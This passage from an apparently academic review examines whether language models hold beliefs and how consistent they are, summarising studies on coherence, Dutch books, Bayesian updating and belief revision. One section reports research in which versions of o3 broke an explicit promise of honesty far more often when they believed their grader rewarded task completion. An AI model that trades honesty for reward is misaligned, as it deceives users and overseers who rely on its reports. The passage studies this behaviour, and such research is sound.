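Contradictory text does not by itself show that a model trained on it has contradictory representations. A historian who quotes letters from both sides in a war can consistently believe that the king claimed victory and the general denied it, without believing both letters. Similarly, a model could predict contradictory text by consistently representing a world where people disagree. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still hold that an inconsistent representation would be no worse if it predicted the text equally well.

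### How a model could acquire the aim

Most people use models that have also been through fine-tuning. Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways a model's internal states could come to have truth as their standard:

- Human raters can reward truthful answers during fine-tuning. Training then selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness.
- A camera or other sensor can connect the model to its surroundings, so that its states respond to what is there, as ours respond to what we see.
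- Developers can choose the pre-training text for its truth. It isn't enough that the text happens to be true, because a standard of correctness depends on what a state is for and not on how well things turn out.

A model with the aim of truth can still produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that pre-training leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Many facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that matches the text well should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Hofweber and colleagues' view implies that these false birthdays would be defects in a model whose developers chose the text for its truth, but not in a model trained only to match text.

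They argue that once a model has the aim of truth, the norms apply to it as they do to people. Its beliefs should be consistent, because an inconsistent set includes a false one, and its credences should be probabilistically coherent because of Joyce's theorem. But they think that norms about changing one's beliefs over time do not yet apply, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. If engineers alter a model so that it believes that Paris is in Italy, the model has not reasoned badly, because the change came from outside. But if it also still believes that Paris is in France and not in Italy, its beliefs violate the requirement of consistency.

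### Measuring a model's credence

Norms about credence are harder to apply, because a language model gives probabilities to pieces of text, not propositions. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model a question. In the simplest version, the model's credence in *p* is the probability it gives to "yes" after "Is it the case that *p*?"

This figure is too low, because the model might agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". Adding up every form of agreement helps, but the total is still too low if the model often avoids the question, for instance by saying that it cannot discuss such matters. The final version therefore ignores evasive answers:

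credence in *p* = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

Suppose a pre-trained model matches its text perfectly, and *p* is the proposition that a certain bridge is safe. In the text, the question of whether the bridge is safe gets some form of "yes" 42% of the time, some form of "no" 18% of the time, and an evasive reply otherwise. The model's credence in *p* is

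0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7.

The question of whether the bridge is *not* safe gets "yes" 33% of the time and "no" 27% of the time, so the credence in not-*p* is

0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.27) = 0.55.

The two credences add up to 1.25. Text can easily have this pattern because different people ask the two questions. Someone who asks whether a bridge is unsafe may well be talking to people who are already worried about it.

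The nearest coherent credences are 0.575 and 0.425. They would be more accurate about the bridge, with a Brier score of 0.36 instead of 0.39 if it is safe and 0.66 instead of 0.69 if it is not. But a pre-trained model is trained only to predict text, and these credences would make it worse at that. It would give "yes" a probability of 57.5% as a direct answer to the first question, when 70% of the direct answers are "yes". If the same model had been fine-tuned for truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues would count its incoherent credences as a fault.

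The definition is meant to leave open whether a model's agreement with not-*p* equals its disagreement with *p*. Rationality may require this, but if the definition guaranteed it, no model could fail the test. The definition also excludes phrases such as "I am quite sure" from the forms of assent, so that researchers can check separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

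But the formula gives a number for any model, including those that Hofweber and colleagues think have no beliefs. In a pre-trained model, 0.7 may just be a forecast of what people will say. The model could represent the bridge as dangerous in every context and still predict, correctly, that most people will call it safe. Its representation of the bridge would then be consistent even though its answers imply credences that add up to 1.25. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their measure fails for models that can lie, because it treats a model's answers as its beliefs.

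### Rewarding truth and rewarding agreement

The case for beliefs in fine-tuned models depends on fine-tuning having truth as its target. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the worry that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Strictly speaking, the ratings therefore favour agreement with the raters. If the raters are right about 95 statements out of 100, a model that says whatever they believe will get a perfect score, while one that always says what is true will lose marks on the other five.

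Raters also contradict one another, so a model trained to agree with them has an inconsistent target, as it did in pre-training.

Hofweber and colleagues note that people face a similar problem, because perception may connect us only to how things appear. But people can discover their mistakes by acting on them. Someone who misjudges a step will trip however it looked, whereas raters who share a model's mistake will keep rewarding it.

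Developers can use questions with known answers instead of relying on raters' opinions. This brings training closer to truth, but the scoring method also matters. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance could still rank below an answer containing errors.

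Most of these tests penalize a wrong answer no more than they penalize no answer, which weakens the argument that the aim of truth requires consistency. Pettigrew's argument against believing both *p* and not-*p* works only if a false belief is worse than a true belief is good. The table shows the results when a test asks separately whether *p* is true and whether not-*p* is true, and gives one point for each correct answer and none for "I don't know".

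| Answers to "*p*?" and "not-*p*?" | No penalty, *p* true | No penalty, *p* false | 9-point penalty, *p* true | 9-point penalty, *p* false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1 | 1 | −8 | −8 |
| Yes, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | −18 |
| Don't know, don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the contradictory answers always earn one point, and no other pair of answers does better both when *p* is true and when it is false. A model that leans towards *p* still has some incentive to be consistent. If *p* is 60% probable, it can expect 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points from answering "yes" and "no", rather than one point from contradicting itself. But two contradictory answers score better than two admissions of ignorance, and the truth norm recommends the opposite.

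Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If the stated level is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so the contradictory answers lose 8 points in total whether or not *p* is true, and saying "I don't know" twice is always better. The same holds for any stated level above 50%, because a mistake then loses more points than a correct answer earns. Training that rewards right answers can therefore support consistency, but only if it also penalizes wrong ones enough.

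Fine-tuning can even weaken the connection between a model's probabilities and the truth. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the probabilities the model gave to its answers after pre-training closely matched how often they were right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, the form of fine-tuning that shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns a high score. A model can therefore gain the aim of answering truthfully while its credences, as Hofweber and colleagues measure them, become less reliable.

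### Models that side with their grader

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the model's answers. If the grader rewards truthful answers, a model that aims at truth will behave the same as one that aims at high scores. Researchers need a case where the two aims conflict to tell the models apart.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by changing what a model believed its grader wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

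The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward.

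In earlier trials, the researchers had described only one party's preferences, and models treated these as evidence of what everyone else wanted. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users. The researchers ruled this out by using two opposing sets of new documents, in which the grader's preferences conflicted with the users'.

OpenAI had not given these versions of o3 any safety training, and the tests covered only programming tasks, so the released model may behave differently. The experiment also examined only what the models said and did, and a model that deceives people may still have accurate beliefs. A model seeking reward needs accurate beliefs about its grader.

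Hofweber and colleagues cannot easily use that last point, however. They argue that pre-trained models lack beliefs because truth is only a means to predicting text for those models. By the same standard, a model for which truth is only a means to reward would also lack beliefs.

If applied strictly, this standard may exclude people too. Evolution favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and true representations were useful for that. A defender of the standard could reply that our beliefs still have the function of being true, because they helped our ancestors by being true. But true representations also help a pre-trained model predict text, at least when errors in the text are scattered. If such usefulness can give a state the aim of truth, pre-training may sometimes be enough. Otherwise, it is unclear how people acquired that aim.

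### What the designers intended

A defender of the argument might appeal to the developers' intentions rather than the details of the scoring. A clock that runs slow is defective because its makers meant it to tell the time, even if every clock from that factory runs slow. Similarly, the developers' wish for truthful models might make truth the standard for a model's states, even if the training is poorly suited to producing them.

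OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revision of the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Honesty and transparency together are one of the new version's five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. OpenAI therefore does not want a model that merely pleases its raters, though the ratings may reward one that does.

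OpenAI's models do not fully match its intentions. When OpenAI tested earlier models against the Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. This does not show that the models lack a purpose, because something can serve its purpose imperfectly, as a slow clock does.

The content of the intention raises a bigger difficulty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This concerns how what a model says relates to its own state. Someone who sincerely reports a false belief is honest, and Ravi is honest when he tells people both of his views about taxes. Honesty in this sense assumes that the model already has beliefs or something like them, and doesn't require them to be true or consistent. Under the Spec, the model should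 also produce work that people can rely on, which is closer to an aim of truth, but applies mainly to what the model produces.

A company's purposes can also differ from the aims it wants its model to have. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own initiative. So the reasons for building a model are not enough to establish its aims.

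Basing belief on intentions also has an odd consequence. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same true text, which one company chose because it was true and the other because it was cheap. The models have the same internal states and give the same answers, but on Hofweber and colleagues' view, perhaps only the first company's model has beliefs. They could reply that functions normally depend on intentions in this way. If a log across a stream breaks under someone's weight, it is a defective bridge if a builder put it there, but not if it fell there by chance. But people usually attribute beliefs to explain behaviour, and the same internal states produce the same behaviour in both models.

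Hofweber and colleagues' own example of a dictionary points to another gap. They doubt that a dictionary knows anything, although it carries information. Yet lexicographers choose every entry for its accuracy, and a false entry is defective because it is false. So belief must require more than representing the world and having truth as a standard of correctness. The obvious difference is that people, unlike dictionaries, use the information they carry to decide what to do.

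### Consistency as a condition for having beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, focus centrally on how a model uses its representations and do not ask what the model is for. They think it is a mistake to infer from a model's training goal that the model does not track truth, because a system may track truth as a means to another goal. Humans do this in at least some areas, although evolution selected for reproduction.

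They propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief. Each comes in degrees:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly satisfies the rules of logic or probability, gives the same verdict when someone rephrases a sentence, and covers combinations such as "*p* and *q*".
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading beliefs about cities also works for beliefs about numbers.
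- Use: the model relies on it when producing its answers.

The second condition gives consistency a different role from the one it has in Hofweber and colleagues' argument. A model needs some consistency before the norm can apply to it at all. Herrmann and Levinstein follow Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis, who held that nobody can make sense of a creature as having beliefs unless those beliefs largely fit together. Suppose a model's states imply that seven is larger than two and also that two is not smaller than seven. If its states conflicted like this everywhere, there would be no answer to what the model believed, so it would have no beliefs to criticise as irrational.

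The conditions have to work together, because many things other than belief are consistent. For example, a model might represent what most Westerners believe, and this could be about as consistent as a representation of what is true. Accuracy alone is not enough either. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the sentences that the model represented as true. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had apparently found something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

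The model might still represent truth in a way that the probe missed. But Herrmann and Levinstein also cite weak evidence from Marks and Tegmark against a single representation of truth. In the models Marks and Tegmark studied, the internal difference between true and false sentences seemed to vary between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore leave open whether any language model has beliefs.

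Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives similar evidence, because the claims about graders in the invented documents changed how often o3 broke its promises. This means o3 was using those claims and not just storing them as a dictionary would.

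The two accounts disagree about the model in the bridge example, whose answers imply credences of 0.7 in *p* and 0.55 in not-*p*. Hofweber and colleagues would call it arational because it has only had pre-training. Herrmann and Levinstein would not decide this from its answers, because they doubt that behaviour alone reveals a language model's beliefs. On their account, the model could have beliefs without any fine-tuning if it contained an accurate and fairly consistent representation of the facts and used it to predict what different people would say.

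Whether a language model would be subject to the truth norm depends on what makes something a belief. If every belief is defective when false, as Hofweber and colleagues hold, and a state can become a belief through its use, then the norm applies to any model with such states, whatever its developers wanted. If a belief needs a history of selection for truth, a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. Their account has the advantage that researchers can test a model for those conditions. A history of selection for truth is harder to establish, because the model's training rewarded truth, approval and lucky guesses together.

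Their coherence condition allows some inconsistency, however. They do not expect perfect coherence from models, any more than from people. A model with a few inconsistent beliefs among thousands that fit together could still count as a believer, and the condition does not settle whether those few are a fault.

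## How inconsistent language models are

To find out how consistent actual models are, researchers have measured three different faults:

- Contradictory answers: a model answers "yes" to a question and "no" to the same question in other words.
- Probabilities that break the axioms: a model gives a bridge a 0.7 probability of being safe and a 0.55 probability of not being safe.
- Faulty revision: a model starts from acceptable answers but changes them badly when it receives new information.

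A model can have one of these faults without the others. Most of the tests cover only models' answers, so they are evidence about a model's beliefs only to the extent that its answers express them.

### Contradictory answers

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 yes-or-no questions and four variants of each. In one question, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and the model has to answer whether the ground is wet. A variant replaces the first premise with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent. Other variants add a double negation, replace the question with its opposite, or change only the grammar. Models could also answer "Cannot be determined". The table shows the results from April 2026.

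| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes clustered on the variants that changed the logic. It got both the original and a grammatical rewording right in 98.7% of cases, but both the original and the contrapositive right in 72.4%. It would have got all five versions right about 95% of the time if it had been as reliable on the variants as on the originals and its mistakes had been independent. The 2025 reasoning model o4-mini was more consistent than the newer GPT-5.4.

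The second column of scores measures correctness as well as consistency, because a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would also fail. This makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which got the original right and at least one variant wrong in 38.6% of cases.

It matters more for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Reasoning greatly improved its handling of multiple negations, but on 250 questions about "all" and "some" it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, always wrongly. If that answer only suspends judgement, a model that gives it to one version of a question and "yes" to another has not contradicted itself. The model is then more like Ali when he accepts both claims about Superman and has no view on whether he can fly. With the "all" and "some" questions excluded, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

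### Betting against a model's forecasts

A model whose probabilities break the axioms can lose money whatever happens, like the person who pays £1.20 for a pair of bets that returns £1. A set of bets that exploits this is called a Dutch book. If the model with inconsistent views about the bridge traded at prices equal to its probabilities, a bettor could sell it two tickets, one paying £1 if the bridge is safe and the other paying £1 if it is not.

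| | Bridge is safe | Bridge is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Received for the "safe" ticket | £0.70 | £0.70 |
| Received for the "not safe" ticket | £0.55 | £0.55 |
| Paid out | −£1.00 | −£1.00 |
| Bettor's profit | £0.25 | £0.25 |

If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit divided by the number of tickets, which is 0.125 here. This is also how far each of the model's probabilities is from the nearest pair that obeys the axioms, 0.575 and 0.425. With more than two events, a computer searches for the most profitable combination of bets. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti guarantees that the search will find a profit exactly when the probabilities break the axioms.

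Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025. In one case, one model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise or no change, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to one or the other happening. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each separate event, sell a third of a ticket on the combined event, and make 0.011 whatever happened.

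GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, came closest to obeying the axioms, with an average profit of 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the furthest away, at 0.199. On average, at least one of its answers would have had to change by about 20 percentage points for the whole set to obey the axioms. The other models fell in between, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The strongest public models of mid-2026 therefore still broke the axioms.

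These scores depend on the number of questions and the logical links between them. Adding a question can never reduce the guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore it, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Among sets of equal size, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's answers were more incoherent when the events were more closely connected.

### How the way of asking affects the score

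When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions in one conversation, its incoherence fell almost to what rounding alone would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar effect with questions about future events. One of its rules was that an event cannot be less probable than a narrower event it includes. For example, a film cannot be less likely to score at least 90% with critics than at least 95%. In separate conversations, the three models mostly broke each rule in more than half the cases. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 cases.

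Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. Results from single conversations may also overstate how coherent the models are. Once a model has written that rain has a probability of 0.7, it can get the probability of no rain by subtraction, so a consistent answer doesn't show that it had coherent credences before it answered.

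Irrelevant remarks can also make a model much less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of their notes made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts more incoherent, some by a factor of about ten. In one of the most harmful, the user gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

The gut feeling is different from the coffee and the phone battery, however. The same words express a hunch that a stock will fall in one conversation and that it will *not* fall in the other, depending on which question the user asked. A forecaster who gave users' hunches a little weight could reasonably give the two outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, because the axioms constrain a person's credences at one time, on one body of evidence, and these two conversations contain different evidence.

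Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some disagreement between answers could be due to chance. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and got the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. Averaging the five answers reduced the model's incoherence only slightly, so chance explains little of it. They ran the other 14 models only once, and chance may have contributed more to those scores.

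Written reasoning has mixed effects. Turning on GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning setting raised its score on Gu and Chen's test by 25 percentage points, but telling it to think step by step raised the score by only 1.4 points. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that models' apparent beliefs shifted as they reasoned. A researcher who compares answers from before and after the reasoning may therefore mistake a change of mind for an inconsistency.

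### Stated probabilities and decisions

A model might state coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it makes a decision. This is hard to detect, because decisions also depend on how bad each mistake would be. A doctor may treat a patient who has only a 30% chance of being ill because she thinks missing the illness would be very bad. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does not require knowing how bad the model considers each mistake. An earlier version, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

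Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about their condition, the patients it diagnoses should have the disease no more often than the others. If they do have it more often, the model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model assessed 200 cases five times in each of four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that was missing from the stated probabilities, though often only a small amount. On average, taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

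They also checked a consequence of the probability axioms. If half of a group smokes, and a model gives a disease a probability of 30% in smokers and 10% in non-smokers, it should give 20% for a member of the group when it doesn't know whether that person smokes. The models' errors on this check were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program. Models that did well on the decision test did not necessarily do well on this one, so a model's stated probabilities can be a fair guide to what it will do and still break the axioms.

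Smolin and Wilder found more consistency in the answers of highly capable models. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. In some questions they asked for a probability, and in others they asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable and depended more on how a question was framed.

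This result is compatible with Dutch book arguments. A model that always overstated its probabilities by a few points would rank cases correctly and still lose money to a bettor. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' internal representations, which showed little exact coherence, and treats coherence as a matter of degree.

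### Updating on evidence

The axioms also govern how credences should respond to evidence. According to Bayes' theorem, the odds between two hypotheses *c*₁ and *c*₂ after evidence *x* should be

Pr(*c*₁ | *x*) / Pr(*c*₂ | *x*) = [Pr(*x* | *c*₁) / Pr(*x* | *c*₂)] × [Pr(*c*₁) / Pr(*c*₂)].

Suppose a model predicting a speaker's favourite author gives Shakespeare twice the probability it gives Jane Austen. The speaker then mentions a preference for "social observers", a remark to which the model gives four times the probability if the speaker favours Austen rather than Shakespeare. The model should now give Austen twice the probability it gives Shakespeare.

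In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how models changed their beliefs with how Bayes' theorem required them to change, given the models' own probabilities. They tested models from five families, none of them fine-tuned or larger than about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better. The correlation between actual and required changes was 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for the largest model, a version of Qwen 2.5.

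Correlation is a lenient measure, because a model that always moved exactly a tenth of the required distance would score perfectly. All the models moved too little, and the largest model moved only about half as far as it should have.

These scores are now out of date. Filbry and colleagues gave five models a description of eight classes of invented proteins, with the exact probabilities of various test results for each, and asked them to work out which class a sample belonged to. Without written reasoning, all five ended up giving the right class a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would give. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal reasoner throughout.

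A harder version required a computer simulation. Models that had no tools to run one sometimes reported results from simulations they had never carried out. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct probabilities once it could write and run code. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from making models answer without working anything out.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

A coherent forecaster should not expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If you are 50% confident of rain now, but expect to be 70% confident on average after tomorrow's forecast, you should already be 70% confident. Otherwise, a bettor can guarantee a profit by combining bets made today with bets made tomorrow. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the gap between your present credence and the one you expect to have is *D*,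 the bettor can take up to *D*/(1 + *D*) of your money. In this example, *D* is 0.2, so you could lose up to a sixth of your money.

In experiments with other kinds of predictive model, Reason and colleagues found that such gaps often changed decisions. But they call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", because how much harm the changes did depended mainly on how accurate the predictions were.

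In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, for this fault. They had the models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation. A model's own answers give it no new evidence about the question, so on average its probabilities should not move, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Showing the model a few answers it had given separately reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning it to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

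The unusual task may have caused some of the drift. On a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time with ordinary questions, but only 50% when it had to answer repeatedly. Its accuracy returned to 78% when it was shown five of its separate answers. The instruction to keep answering seems to have disrupted the model's answers, so the drift probably exaggerates how unstable the model is in normal use.

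### Dropping the right beliefs

Bayes' theorem applies to credences. For all-or-nothing beliefs, the best-known theory of revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Makinson had described the preface paradox twenty years earlier. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes revision as removing whatever conflicts with the new belief and then adding the new belief. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains that AGM's rules are meant to capture the idea that beliefs should change as little as possible.

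*AGM-Bench*, also from ICLR 2026, tests seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios. The table gives its main results for single revisions.

| Rule | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information | Mostly kept |
| Consistency | End up with consistent beliefs | Mostly kept |
| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond what the new information and the old beliefs together imply | Often broken |
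| Preservation | Keep beliefs that the new information does not affect | Often broken |

Someone who learns that a train leaves at six rather than five should still believe that it goes to Leeds. The models usually ended up with consistent beliefs, but a model can easily achieve this by discarding more beliefs than necessary. A ban on inconsistent beliefs does not specify which ones to give up, and the models were much worse at choosing these than at avoiding contradictions.

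Language models shouldn't always accept new information. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) points out that users sometimes tell chatbots false things, and that a model may keep its beliefs truer and more coherent by doubting those claims.

When the models in *AGM-Bench* had to make several revisions in a row, they kept information they should have dropped and dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance declined faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so these results may not hold for current reasoning models.

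Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, isolated one of these mistakes. The models they tested tended to abandon a conclusion when they lost one reason for it, even if another reason still supported it. The researchers told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, B had both priority and the highest score, and the researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority. B was still the right choice, but in cases like this the models were right only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal meant that the answer should change, they were right 93.1% of the time.

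Asking the question again may have suggested to the models that their first answer was wrong. Park and colleagues tested this by telling five of the models not to assume that the answer should change. Where the answer should stay the same, the instruction raised accuracy by only about nine percentage points, so the effect of asking again explains at most part of the problem. Letting all ten models write a short explanation before answering helped more, raising accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5%.

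### Controlling what a model has read

Developers can also try to change what a model believes by adjusting its parameters, a technique known as model editing. Hase and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for inconsistent answers from an edited model. The editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the people who wrote its training text instead. These explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary model, partly because nobody knows exactly what its training text supports.

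Hase and colleagues therefore created their own text, with a known amount of inconsistency. They generated 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) of simple sentences about an imaginary world, using names and relations from the public database Wikidata. Sentences could contradict each other about a fact, but the true version was always the most common. Some facts also made others more likely. For example, a person who had studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. A statistical program could count the sentences to calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe before and after an edit.

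They then trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the imaginary world, this meant that she was most likely a politician instead of a Hollywood producer. The model learned the new fact about her education but did not infer the change in her likely job. Across all the edits that should have changed a second fact, the edited model got that second fact right only 1% of the time.

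The model also broke the probability axioms before it was edited. Its average error on the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1 was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards, so the editing method cannot be the main cause. Disagreements in the training text do not justify the error either, because an ideal reasoner could have learned from the same text and still obeyed the axioms. Hase and colleagues think the model memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" without learning what those words mean, which points to a lack of ability. They expect that a larger model might do better. But this model had only been pre-trained, so the experiment does not show how much of the inconsistency in fine-tuned models comes from still imitating their training text.

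## Whether more consistent models are more accurate

If inconsistency is bad only because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, making a model more consistent should tend to make it more accurate. Researchers can test this because they can score consistency and accuracy separately.

Much of the evidence comes from forecasting, where researchers speak of "consistency" but measure probabilistic coherence. Joyce's theorem guarantees that any incoherent set of forecasts has a more accurate coherent alternative, but this applies only to the set's total score, not to each forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, and the nearest coherent forecasts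 are 0.45 and 0.45. If the candidate loses, this correction improves the total Brier score from 0.41 to 0.405 (lower is better). But the score for the first forecast worsens from 0.16 to 0.2025, so someone who had asked only that question would have been better off without the correction.

### Do coherent forecasters forecast better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared coherence with accuracy in forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They also wrote related questions to test ten rules of probability, and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. Under the rule for conditional probabilities,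 for example, the probability that a bill will pass, multiplied by the probability that the president will sign it if it passes, should equal the probability that both will happen.

The table shows how strongly violations of some of these rules correlated with Brier scores. A positive number means that forecasters who broke the rule less were more accurate.

| | Prediction websites | News articles |
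|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on a general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

In the last row, errors on college-level exam questions, which do not test coherence, predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as the ten rules together. This suggests that much of the correlation arises because better models are both more coherent and better at forecasting, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of it. The conditional rule predicted accuracy much better than the exam errors did on both sets of questions, but the number of forecasters was small.

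Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) found "no clear trends" when they compared models' yes-or-no answers in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They asked models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI about sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". When a model accepted the first two, they counted its answers as coherent if it also accepted the third. Larger Claude and Mistral models tended to do somewhat better, but Claude-instant-1.2 was an exception, coming first in both accuracy and coherence. Fine-tuning the Mistral models to follow instructions made little difference to either. The coherence measure is also easy to satisfy, because a model that says "yes" to everything gets a perfect score.

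Equally accurate models can also differ greatly in consistency, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini did on Gu and Chen's test.

### Making forecasts coherent

To find out whether coherence makes models more accurate, researchers have to make a model more coherent and see whether its accuracy changes, rather than just compare different models.

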